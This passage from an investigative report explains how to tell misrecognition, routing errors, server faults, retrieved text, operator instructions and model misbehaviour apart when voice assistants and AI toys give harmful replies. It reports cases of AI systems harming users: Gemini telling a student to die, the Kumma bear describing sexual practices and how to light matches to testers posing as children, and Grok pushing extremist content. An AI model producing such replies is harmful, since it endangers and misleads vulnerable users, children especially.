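The same study gives an example of the attribution problem. A user asked for rap music, and the recogniser transcribed the request correctly, but the direct-audio model chose rock. It may have misheard "rap", or it may have understood the word and filled in the wrong genre. Without a transcript from inside the model, investigators can't tell which from the output alone.

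### Reading the implied transcript

Billa also looked for such a transcript inside Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, using a technique called the logit lens. With Ultravox it works like this:

1. The sound enters the language model as a row of vectors, and each layer of the model changes them a little.
2. After the last layer, the model normally compares a vector with every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, and gives each one a score.
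3. The logit lens carries out this scoring early, on vectors taken from a middle layer, at the positions that hold the sound.
4. The highest-scoring words, read in order, are the implied transcript. The researcher then checks how many of them the speaker really said.

Almost none of the words matched in the first half of Ultravox's layers, but 34% matched at the last layer. A passage containing "House of Commons on April 27th 1992" came out as "the House of Commons in July". Qwen2-Audio's match rate peaked at 23%, with fragments in several languages.

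Billa tested how much these rough transcripts contain by giving Ultravox's to a fresh copy of Llama 3.1. On news topics, the copy agreed with Ultravox almost perfectly (κ = 0.94), because a word like "football" is enough to identify the topic. Agreement was only 0.14 on sentiment and 0.25 on common-sense questions. For a harmful reply, the lens might reveal that a model had taken a question to be about death, but it could not be trusted to recover the one misheard word that led to the reply.

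The implied transcript could also be a by-product that the model never uses. Concept erasure tests this by removing the information and checking whether the model still works. Billa took the model's internal vectors for many recordings with known words and found the directions from which a linear formula could predict the text. He then deleted these directions at nine layers while the model ran. As a control, he deleted the same number of random directions.

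Without the text directions, both models scored between 0% and 0.3% on every task. The random deletion lowered Ultravox's score on news topics only from 82.9% to 78.9%, although it did more damage on some other tasks. Billa concludes that the models depend on their internal text. This seems right, but the drop may be a little too large for that to explain alone. A model that had only lost track of the speaker's words could still guess, and would get about half of the two-way sentiment questions right. A score near zero suggests that it had stopped giving usable answers. The deletion also continued while the model wrote its answer, so it may have damaged writing as well as listening.

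Both techniques require the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Billa could not apply them to Gemini because outsiders can only reach it over the internet. A toymaker that rents a closed model, and anyone investigating the toy, would have the same problem. Results for Ultravox cannot establish whether ChatGPT's voice mode forms an internal transcript, but OpenAI and Google could run these tests on their own models.

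### The same request as text and as speech

A paired test needs no weights. The tester gives a model the same request once as text and once as speech, keeps everything else the same, and compares the replies. Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Text to Voice*, did this with 313 requests that required the model to call a software tool with the right settings. They used six synthetic voices, and also gave the spoken requests to a cascade. The scores, out of 100, were:

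| Model | Text | Speech | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 73.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 |

Speech lowered scores by between 1.8 and 4.8 points, so most of the failures were unrelated to sound. Making the text requests vaguer lowered Qwen3-Omni's score by 24.6 points.

Laskar and colleagues then examined the cases where a model succeeded with text but failed with speech. The most common error was choosing the right tool but filling in a wrong value, at 57.2% of these cases for Gemini, 54.3% for GPT-Realtime and 39.5% for Qwen3-Omni. Misheard words probably caused many of these errors. But in 25.8% to 37.4% of cases, the model made the wrong decision about whether to use a tool at all, and misheard words may not be the cause.

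Some of the differences were probably due to chance. Qwen3-Omni had 329 such failures in 1,878 spoken attempts, or about 18%, yet its average score fell by only 1.8 points. The two figures are scored differently, but the gap between them suggests that the model also got many requests right in speech and wrong in text. Testers therefore need to run each version many times, because a single pair of replies proves little.

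To investigate a harmful reply, testers should give the model the original recording and, separately, the correct words as text. If the recording repeatedly gets a harmful reply and the text repeatedly gets a harmless one, the cause is related to the audio. The model could have misheard a word, or it could be reacting to the speaker's tone or a second voice in the background. Its safety training could also work less well on speech than on text. Testing a clear recording of someone else saying the same words would help narrow this down. If the reply is still harmful, the model may handle those words badly whenever they are spoken. If the reply is harmless, the cause is more likely to be in the original recording.

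If both versions get the harmful reply, mishearing isn't needed to explain it, and the model or its instructions become the most likely causes. The model may still have misheard the user at the time.

Keeping everything else the same is difficult. OpenAI lets developers load earlier messages into a new conversation, but not the assistant's spoken turns, so a reconstructed spoken conversation will differ slightly from the original.

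### When the text is right and the sound is wrong

Speech output can fail too. In June 2026, a family asked Alexa, Amazon's assistant, to count from 1 to 40 with their children and heard breathing and guttural noises between the numbers. Android Authority's *Alexa is scaring the heck out of one family* (2026) reports that the user reproduced the noises at least 10 times. The site's staff could not reproduce them, but suspected that one of the AI models behind Alexa+, the newer version of the assistant, might be the cause. Amazon later traced the fault to its text-to-speech engine, which had trouble with long sequences such as lists of numbers, according to Android Authority's *Alexa no longer sounds possessed, as Amazon fixes bizarre noises* (2026).

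Alexa had told the user that the sounds came from something in the "environment". An assistant's explanation of its own noises is very weak evidence of their cause, because a language model that only writes text for a separate speech engine may have no information about how the speech sounded.

Alexa also skipped and repeated numbers. A log of the text sent to the speech engine would show where this went wrong. If the text contained every number from 1 to 40 in order, the speech engine was at fault; if not, the problem started earlier. McNeal (2026), in *Amazon Alexa won't stop saying 'lalala' and users are creeped out*, describes a fault from the autumn in which Alexa repeated "la" for several minutes. Amazon confirmed that this was a bug affecting a small share of Alexa+ users and began to release a fix, according to PCWPlus' *Percekig csak lalalázott az Alexa, az Amazon már javítja a hibát*.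 The same log would help here, because language models sometimes get stuck repeating a word and speech engines can get stuck on a sound, so the noise alone doesn't identify the stage at fault.

A model that produces sound directly may have no earlier text to check. In 2025 OpenAI warned that ChatGPT's voice mode, since replaced by GPT-Live, occasionally produced "unintended sounds resembling ads, gibberish, or background music" (quoted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT just got a major upgrade to its Advanced Voice Mode*). The Decoder's *ChatGPT's voice is now more natural* reports that one user heard what seemed to be an advertisement in the middle of a conversation, although OpenAI did not serve ads at the time. The model may have learned such sounds from its training recordings, as Whisper seems to have learned "thanks for watching" from online videos.

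Google can supply a transcript of its model's speech if the developer switches this on, but a transcript of words may leave out a growl or a burst of music. On OpenAI's service, when a user interrupts a reply, the developer's software can remove the part the user did not hear. OpenAI then also deletes the text transcript from its server, so that no unheard text remains in the conversation. If a child shouts over a frightening reply, the transcript of that reply could therefore be lost unless the toymaker has already saved a copy.

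## Routing errors: a request heard correctly and sent to the wrong place

An assistant that transcribes a request correctly still has to decide where to send it. If it chooses wrongly, the reply can be harmful even though every later stage works as designed.

### How a classic router works

Before language models took over this job, voice assistants usually routed requests in a fixed series of steps. *AutoNLU* (Sethi, Savenkov and colleagues, 2021) describes one such system at Facebook. A domain classifier sorts each request into a broad subject, such as music, news or timers, and passes it to a parser for that subject. The parser picks the intent and marks the words that supply its details. "Play my running playlist" goes to the music parser, which labels it as a request to play music and marks "running" as the playlist's name.

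The assistant has to match the name in the request to something that exists, such as a playlist, a contact or a lamp. If more than one reading is still possible, it ranks them and acts on the best.

Suppose a child says "Play The Three Little Pigs", wanting the story, and the recogniser gets every word right. With made-up scores, the steps might go like this:

1. The domain classifier gives music 0.50 and stories 0.45.
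2. The parsers for both domains read "The Three Little Pigs" as a title, each with a confidence of 0.9.
3. The music catalogue has a song with exactly that title, a match of 1.0. The closest story has a slightly longer title, a match of 0.8.
4. The song scores 0.50 × 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.45, and the story scores 0.45 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.324. The assistant plays the song.

An assistant can hear a child's request for a fairy tale correctly and still play a song full of swearing, even though no language model composed the words. In a design like Facebook's, the domain classifier passes the request to a single parser, so if it chose music, the story would never become a candidate.

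The errors that Sethi and colleagues list include two misrouted requests for children's songs. The router sent "play baby shark" and "play wheels on the bus" to the intent for playing music, but the correct label was a separate intent for playing media. These mistakes were probably harmless, but they are the same kind of confusion.

An assistant can also match a name to the wrong devices. AI Directory (2026) reports that Google changed its home assistant in March so that "Turn off the kitchen" would affect only the lights, not plugs or other devices in the room. Before the change, the command could have cut power to a freezer on a smart plug.

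### Language models that choose tools

In many newer assistants, a language model routes requests. It receives the transcript and a list of tools, such as a timer or a music player, each with a name and description. The model either calls a tool or answers the user itself, so it can mistakenly answer a command with conversation instead of calling a tool.

Google's Broadcast feature, which plays a spoken message on the other speakers in a home, seems to have had this kind of error. Android Authority's *Google is fixing a frustrating Gemini bug affecting Google Home Broadcasts* (2026) reports a Reddit user's complaint in July that the feature had been broken for several days, with Gemini answering messages instead of sending them. When the user said "Time for dinner", it replied "I don't eat." When the user said "It's time to go", it replied with something like "Oh, ok, let's cancel that for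 now, then". Google said it was working on a fix.

Mishearing is unlikely, because a system that missed the word "dinner" would hardly have replied about eating. It is less clear why the request was misrouted. The model may have ignored an instruction to broadcast, or the assistant may have asked for the message and then lost track of having asked. On August 20 Google announced an update that split broadcasting into two steps, according to ChannelNews' *Google's Latest Gemini for Home Update Is Frustrating Users*. The replies were funny, but if the message had been a warning about broken glass on the stairs, nobody in the other rooms would have heard it.

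Another Google fault involved a question much like the one the BBC reporter asked My Baby Bunny. Android Authority describes a user who asked a Nest Hub, a smart display, to define a word. Gemini replied that it could only translate words into other languages, which Google called a bug. Gemini can define words, so the request may have reached a translation tool, or instructions written for one. The case suggests that a simple vocabulary question can end up in the wrong part of an assistant, which makes it a little more plausible that the toy's crisis message was a routing error.

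Tool descriptions are a common source of routing errors. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, gives ambiguous descriptions as the likely cause when Claude calls the wrong tool. It advises developers to explain when to use each tool as well as what it does.

Long lists of tools also cause errors. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, Claude becomes significantly worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from. Anthropic recommends hiding most of the tools and letting Claude search for them, then choose from the three to five most relevant results. The response records the search query, the tools found and the one Claude called, so an investigator can tell whether the search missed the right tool or Claude chose the wrong one from the results.

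Distinguishing a wrong choice of tool from model misbehaviour is useful even when the same model picks the tool and writes the reply, because the remedy may be different. A developer can often correct a bad choice by rewriting one tool's description, without changing the model.

### Routers that choose between models

A router can also select which language model will answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picks between them. The choice is based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needs, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router continuously on evidence such as users switching models by hand.

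GPT-5's router, the component that chose between the model's versions, failed almost as soon as the model launched in August 2025. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the router was down for part of a day and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. Many people therefore formed their first impression of the model while its router was broken.

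The following month, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Its tests had shown that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system switched models for single messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to The Decoder, users would not otherwise notice the switch.

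Two consecutive replies in a conversation could therefore come from different models, so a sudden change of tone would not necessarily mean that either model had malfunctioned. A user who asked ChatGPT which model was active might get the name of the model answering that question rather than the one that wrote the troubling message before it.

A safety router can cause harm by missing signs of distress, so that someone in a crisis gets a reply from the less careful model. It can also cause harm by reacting to a harmless message, because someone with an ordinary question may then get a reply meant for a person in danger.

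OpenAI has changed these arrangements several times since, so an investigator has to find out how the product routed requests on the day of the incident. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of its free tier and cheap Go plan to a reasoning model, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Paying users can now choose a model and how long it should think, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, although ChatGPT may continue with another model when they reach a usage limit. Since September, the second model that ChatGPT's voice mode consults can be GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) discusses better training and short notes about earlier conversations but does not mention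 switching models, so it is unclear whether the safety router is still in use.

Users sometimes find evidence of a switch themselves. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber posted data from the server's response that listed GPT-5.6 Pro as the selected model and GPT-5.5 mini, a much weaker one, as the "resolved" model. A user in *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* (2026) found a similar mismatch and had seen no notice about it. The mismatch disappeared on the afternoon of August 26.

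These reports do not prove a fault. When OpenAI closed the report *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, it said that it had worked on improving the behaviour, but also that it may temporarily limit access to some models because of account activity, so the switch may have been deliberate. Either way, a user who judged GPT-5.6 by those replies was probably judging a different model.

### Server faults that looked like a worse model

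Even after a router has picked the right model, the request still has to reach a server that runs it properly. In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had become worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had quietly changed its models or was limiting them to save computing power. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company eventually found three separate technical faults. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) gives the details, and Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of incident notices, supplies some of the dates:

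- **Wrong servers.** An error related to the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. It began on August 5 and affected a small percentage of requests until August 29, when it started to spread. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The fault ended on September 4.
- **Corrupted output.** A configuration mistake on servers with Google's TPU chips caused errors while they were generating text. Some replies contained odd characters or broken code. The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 from August 25 to 28 and Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2.
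- **Faulty token selection.** Once the model has scored the possible next tokens, the server picks one from a few of the highest-scoring, known as the top k. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates this step into instructions for the chip, made the selection go wrong. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

InfoQ gives a share of affected requests only for the first fault, which is also the only routing error of the three. In the other two, the request reached the right model, but something went wrong while the server was running it. The token selection fault is especially easy to misdiagnose, because the server can choose a poor word even when the model has scored every word correctly. Retraining the model would not have helped, but someone who found nothing wrong with the transcript, the route or the instructions would conclude that the model was to blame.

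Anthropic's internal checks missed the faults at first. The company runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Rare faults are also hard to catch with an ordinary test. If 1% of requests go to the wrong server, a test of 100 questions will include about one misrouted request, and one bad answer looks like chance.

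In its notices, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it identify and isolate the faults. It promised to make its tests more sensitive, run them in more parts of the system, and build better tools for investigating complaints while protecting users' privacy. Mike Hearn, a software engineer quoted by InfoQ, thought the more basic problem was an apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of software.

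Something similar happened in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traces another wave of complaints to three changes in the product:

- On March 4 it lowered the default amount of reasoning, because long waits made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26 it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude became forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
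- On April 16 it added an instruction to keep replies short, which lowered scores by 3% in one evaluation. It removed the instruction on April 20.

None of these was a routing error or a change to the model. But each affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic could not reproduce the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug harder to reproduce, one by hiding it in most sessions, and the company took more than a week to find the cause. It again credits users who sent in specific, reproducible examples.

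InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) also mentions a complaint about routing. Users said that Claude Code passed tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in detailed logs. InfoQ also describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. She could document the change from the logs, but Anthropic had to investigate to establish which product changes had caused it.

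These accounts describe poor answers and bad code, not dangerous replies. But they show that a sudden change in an assistant's behaviour is weak evidence that the model has changed.

### Finding a routing error

The most direct check is to compare the chosen route with the transcript. A reviewer reads the transcript without seeing what the assistant did, writes down where the request should have gone, and then looks at where it went. But the reviewer can be wrong. Sethi and colleagues found that labelling mistakes were a "surprisingly common" source of apparent errors. Failed requests are often hard to classify, and a company may change its list of intents before it updates its reviewers' instructions.

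No company can check millions of requests by hand. Their system, AutoNLU, therefore picked out the ones the router was least sure about. Each request received an uncertainty score:

uncertainty = 1 − confidence in the chosen intent

Sethi and colleagues took the 10,000 requests with the highest scores from about one million made over 30 days in 2021. Of these, 5,620 belonged to tasks that had failed, compared with 1,394 in a random sample of the same size. The method takes little extra work because the system already stored the confidence scores.

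A router's uncertainty score is much better for finding errors in bulk than for ruling out a routing error in a particular case. In a separate test on 20,000 requests, only 27% of the misclassified ones had an uncertainty above 0.5. One listed request, "play the news", went to the wrong intent with an average confidence of over 99%. Low confidence does not prove a routing error either, because a garbled transcript can also lower a router's confidence.

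Their automatic measure counted a task as successful if the assistant finished by giving the user some information instead of an error message. By that standard, "I don't eat" might well count as a success. This weakness matters more for harmful replies, because confident, dangerous advice might well count as a success too.

Once a routing error is found, a classic router is fairly easy to correct. Sethi and colleagues added training examples based on 1,207 failed requests, and the share of those requests that the system handled correctly rose from 5.5% to 70.6%. Adding the exact requests raised it to 95.8%, although the system was then being tested on requests it had already seen in training. Both versions also did slightly better on a random sample of real requests.

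For a single incident, the runner-up intents are more useful than the top intent's confidence alone. In the made-up example, a log would show the song at 0.45 and the story at 0.324, showing that the system ranked the right answer second. If the story is missing from the candidates, the error happened earlier, probably in the domain classifier. The log includes these candidates only if someone configured the system to save them. A language model that chooses tools may leave a record of only the call it made, with no ranked list.

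With a recording and a log of each stage, three comparisons separate the main causes:

| Cause | Does the transcript match the recording? | Does the route suit the transcript? | Does the reply suit the route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrecognition | No | Yes | Yes |
| Routing error | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | No |

The first "no" shows where the trouble started, although a request can go wrong at more than one stage. If the model chose the wrong tool because of a misheard word, the error belongs in the top row, since the tool suited the words the model received. For the bottom row, the investigator should rule out bad instructions and server faults like Anthropic's before blaming the model, because they produce the same pattern.

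Without logs, the reply can offer a clue. "I don't eat" matches the subject of the request but not its purpose, which is typical of a command wrongly treated as conversation. My Baby Bunny's "I can't help with killing you" has no connection to the reporter's question, so it gives no sign that the toy heard her correctly. A fixed crisis script would seem just as unrelated even if the toy had heard her correctly, because its wording does not depend on the question. A bad routing rule misfires on the same words whoever says them, so asking the toy the same question in several clear voices, after the same lead-up, would help distinguish a routing error from a mishearing.

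## The generative model, and the text and instructions it was given

The user's words may be only a small part of the prompt that a language model answers. An assistant can therefore hear a request correctly, send it to the right place and still say something harmful that the model did not originate. Before blaming the model, an investigator has to show four things:

1. The model received the words that the user said.
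2. The request reached the model that the maker intended, and the server ran it properly.
3. Nothing else in the prompt supplied the harmful content or asked for it.
4. The words the user heard came from the model, and not from a filter or a fixed script.

The third is usually the hardest to show from outside, because few toymakers publish their instructions. People often blame the model by elimination, which works only if they have thought of every other possible cause.

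It can even be unclear which model was responsible. Stan gives My Baby Bunny's original name as Doubao, also the name of a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, but the listing's web address mentions ChatGPT. The Alilo rabbit supposedly ran on a small version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. But Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no traffic from the company's domain.

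### Retrieved text

In December 2019, British tabloids reported that Alexa had told a woman to kill herself. Danni Morritt, who said that Alexa "just went rogue", had asked it about the cardiac cycle, the sequence of events in a heartbeat. Alexa replied that heartbeats were bad for the planet because they kept people alive to use up natural resources, and told her to stab herself "for the greater good".

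The Washington Times (2019) traced the words to Wikipedia, whose article on the cardiac cycle had contained an identical passage. Wikipedia's public edit history showed that someone with an internet address in India had added the passage in June 2019, and that it was gone within hours. Amazon said only that it had investigated the error and fixed it.

This attribution is about as strong as one can be without a company's logs. Several odd sentences would not match word for word by chance, and anyone can check the edit history. The passage disappeared from Wikipedia in June, but newspapers wrote about Alexa's reply in December. Either Morritt heard the reply long before the story appeared, or Alexa was reading from an old copy of the page, in which case correcting Wikipedia did not correct Alexa's answer.

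An assistant can also give a false answer when its source is accurate. In October 2024 a reader told the British fact-checking charity Full Fact that Alexa had cited its website when saying that a research facility in Alaska had generated the Northern Lights. Full Fact had published an article explaining that this was untrue. When Full Fact (2024) asked more questions, Alexa cited the charity for several other claims it had debunked, including one that Members of Parliament can claim £50 for breakfast.

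Full Fact inferred the cause from the layout of its own pages. Almost every fact check begins with a box stating the claim and another giving the verdict, and Alexa's answers looked like the text of the claim box alone. But Alexa also quoted one of the charity's fact checks correctly. Amazon admitted the answers were wrong but did not explain them at first, and Full Fact said it could not be certain of the cause.

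Later evidence confirms the main point of this inference. Full Fact's *Amazon’s Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (2024) describes a second round of tests, in which Alexa gave five false answers that it attributed to fact checkers in Australia and the Philippines. Amazon then said its automated systems had pulled the responses "out of context" from websites that state false claims in order to debunk them, though it did not mention boxes. The problem was not unique to Amazon, since Google's assistant had also read out the false claim about the Northern Lights when Full Fact asked what its website said about them.

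Retrieved text can also be out of date. Alexa told Full Fact that Apple had removed the messaging app Telegram from its store. Alexa may have found an article from 2018, when this was true.

In all these cases, Alexa seems to have read out passages that people had written, so there was no model misbehaviour. Its words matched the source, which made the source easy to find. Many newer assistants give the retrieved passages to a language model, which writes an answer in its own words. A search for the exact phrase may find nothing, so the investigator needs a record of the passages that the model received. But a good model might detect that a passage about the heartbeat ends by recommending suicide.

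### Instructions

A bad instruction often shows up as the same subject recurring in answers to unrelated questions. On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, started telling people on the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they asked. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives an example in which a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics.

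xAI blamed a change to Grok's prompt, made without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout 'White Genocide'* quotes the company as saying that the change directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". Whoever made it had got around the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised more checks, and it has since published Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

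The explanation fits what users saw. The replies concerned one subject, reached many people at once and had stopped by the next day. A fault learned in training would probably have appeared before that morning. However, *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* reports that the company did not disclose how Grok was changed or who was responsible, so outsiders have to rely on xAI's account of what the instruction said.

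Grok's own statements are not enough to establish what instructions it was given. In one exchange it said its prompt instructed it to accept the genocide narrative as real. When CNBC asked, it denied that anyone had programmed it to promote such ideas, according to eWeek. A model may be able to quote its instructions, since they are part of its prompt, but it can also make them up. The denial could have been accurate if CNBC asked after xAI had removed the change to the prompt.

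In July 2025, Grok published antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". In its apology, xAI said that an update to software upstream of the bot, separate from the language model, had been active for 16 hours. The update had brought back old instructions, including to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to worry about offending politically correct people. According to xAI, this made Grok repeat extremist views from other users' posts.

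Under the definition used here, a model that obeys a bad instruction is not misbehaving, because model misbehaviour requires sound instructions. This definition helps identify the repair, since xAI could stop the replies by changing the prompt back. Developers also have legitimate reasons to want odd instructions followed. A history teacher might ask a chatbot to argue like a wartime propagandist so that a class can analyse the argument.

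However, a model that will repeat any falsehood for whoever controls its prompt is itself flawed, and the next bad instruction will expose the flaw again. A model with firmer limits might have answered the baseball question and ignored the rest.

The cause depends partly on how much of the harm was already in the instruction. If xAI's account of the May incident is right, the instruction named the topic and the response, so most of the blame belongs to whoever wrote it. The July instructions asked Grok to be blunt and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, and none of those xAI listed mentioned Hitler. Grok either produced the references to Hitler itself or picked them up from the posts. The July case is therefore closer to model misbehaviour than xAI's explanation implies. Giving the same instructions and posts to several other models would help to test this. If the others were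 only rude, Grok's model was part of the cause.

xAI also had an interest in its explanations. An employee who broke the rules, or a faulty update, is less damaging to a company that sells a language model than a fault in the model would be.

### Safety messages that frighten

A filter or fixed script meant to prevent harm can itself upset a child if its safety message comes at the wrong moment. Researchers at the University of Cambridge observed children under five with talking toys. When one child said "I love you" to a toy, it replied with a "friendly reminder" to "please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided", according to CHIA's *New report calls for AI toy safety standards*. The assistant probably heard the child correctly, because those words might well trigger a rule about emotional attachment. A filter for dangerous content would not flag the reply.

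A fixed script should produce the same words each time. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports that in tests by the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, the robot Miko 3 often answered questions about sex and drugs with "I think a grown-up could help explain it better". Repeating a sentence in response to different questions suggests either a script or an instruction to use that line. Nobody has reported hearing My Baby Bunny repeat "I can't help with killing you".

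The rest of that toy's reply does suggest that someone had prepared it for children. Gach quotes it as telling the reporter to go to "the nearest adult, neighbor or trusted person". A couple of turns earlier, its odd advice about leaking fluid had also ended with telling "a trusted adult or a doctor". The repetition could come from an instruction such as "if the child may be in trouble, refer them to a trusted adult", with the model writing the sentences around it. In that case, the model could have clumsily improvised the first half of the crisis message and followed the toymaker's guidance in the second. However, language models often recommend trusted adults when the user appears to be a child, so the repetition could also occur without such an instruction.

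If a script or filter produced the reply, the model may have written something different that nobody heard. The log should therefore include both the model's draft and the text sent to the speech engine.

### The user's own words

The harmful words may also come from the person speaking. In late November 2026, 52 members of the UK Parliament called for AI chatbot toys to come off sale until proven safe. According to the headline of *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026), a toy "repeats request for child to jump off a balcony". The article's web address indicates that the request came from a tester.

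A toy that tells a child to jump off a balcony is dangerous whether it invented the sentence or repeated it, but the distinction matters for finding the cause. If the tester said "Tell the child to jump off the balcony" and the toy did so, its speech recognition worked and it followed the request. The fault would be that nothing in the model's training, the toymaker's instructions or a filter stopped it. If the tester said "Repeat after me", the toy may have handled the sentence as part of a copying game, perhaps without using a language model. If the toy brought the request up again later, it may have saved it in a summary of the conversation and treated it as an instruction.

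The tester's exact words are therefore essential evidence. If a recording begins with the toy's reply, listeners could miss that the toy was repeating what the tester had said. An investigator should also look for earlier requests in the conversation, because a language model may receive these along with the latest message. For example, an older sibling who had played with the toy an hour before could have supplied the words it repeated.

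Some products make copying more dangerous. *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) describes a listing for an AI bunny with "voice cloning", which lets it speak in a parent's voice. A small child might well obey a bad instruction in that voice.

### Cases that point to the model

In November 2024, CBS News reported on a graduate student in Michigan who was using Google's chatbot Gemini for coursework about ageing. After a long series of ordinary questions, Gemini told him that he was a burden on society and asked him to die. Google said that language models sometimes give nonsensical responses, that this response broke its rules, and that it had taken steps to prevent similar ones.

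The student typed his questions, so mishearing was not the cause, and the conversation could be read online. His last message seems to have included quiz questions copied from elsewhere. Copied text can contain words the user has not noticed, but the visible text contained no request for abuse. A server fault like the ones that affected Claude is also unlikely, because those tended to corrupt the output, whereas Gemini's message was grammatical and consistent throughout.

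The model is by far the most likely source. Some doubt remains because users cannot see everything involved, such as Google's instructions, and Google did not publish a detailed cause. "Nonsensical" is an odd description of a message with such a clear meaning. The message may have been connected to the coursework, since a conversation about the difficulties of old age could easily have included the idea of people becoming a burden.

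The tests of the teddy bear Kumma provide more evidence because they include many conversations. Murray and colleagues bought four AI toys but could test only three because the fourth could not stay connected to the internet. They asked about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, first in short exchanges and then in sessions of ten minutes to an hour.

In short exchanges, Kumma tended to give a little information and change the subject. When asked what cocaine was, it called cocaine a harmful drug and suggested talking about something fun. But it did say where to find knives, pills and matches. Its responses became much worse in longer sessions. One conversation moved from the cartoon *Peppa Pig* to dating, and when the researcher then mentioned "kink", Kumma described several sexual practices and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In sessions of up to an hour,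 it brought up sexual role-play involving teachers and students, and parents and children, without being asked about either.

These results meet the first condition convincingly. Kumma records only while someone holds down a button in its paw, so it could not have picked up a stray conversation. Its answers also followed the researchers' questions for many turns, which would be very unlikely if it had been misrecognising their speech.

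The second condition needs more care because Kumma's owner can choose between language models. The sexual conversations used the default, OpenAI's GPT-4o, but Kumma was running a model from the French company Mistral when it gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. Combs (2025) mentions both findings in one sentence, so a reader could easily assume that the same model produced both.

Murray and colleagues could not fully check the third condition because they did not have FoloToy's instructions to the model. Those instructions might explain some details, such as why Kumma regularly ended its answers with a question, which the researchers list among the ways it kept users talking. An instruction to do this would have been harmless in a conversation about dinosaurs, but after a list of sexual practices it would have produced the question about what to explore. GPT-4o might also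 end its answers with questions without being told to.

Comparison with another toy suggests that the instructions and filters are important. Curio's Grok, a talking rocket unrelated to xAI's chatbot, kept to clear limits even in long sessions. Murray and colleagues believe that it too relies partly on OpenAI's technology, though they could not find out which model it uses. If the models were similar, much of the difference must come from what each company built around them. Miko 3 avoided the problem in another way, as it seemed to forget each prompt before the next, so a conversation could not drift gradually towards sex.

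The researchers also contributed by repeatedly returning to sexual subjects, and they acknowledge that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions. OpenAI has said that in long conversations "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In a short test, *AI Teddy Bears* put about 20 questions based on the PIRG report to a different AI bear, Witpaw, which resisted most of them. The test did not include long conversations, where Kumma had done worst.

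A model can misunderstand a word even when the assistant has heard it correctly. In an account included in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, R.J. Cross of PIRG said that a colleague had asked Kumma where to find matches, and it had suggested dating apps, ending its list with "kink". The model chose the wrong meaning, and a perfect transcript would not have helped because both kinds of match are spelled the same. Cross said that "kink" then worked as a "trigger word" in later tests, so Kumma apparently introduced the word in one conversation and the researchers did so in others.

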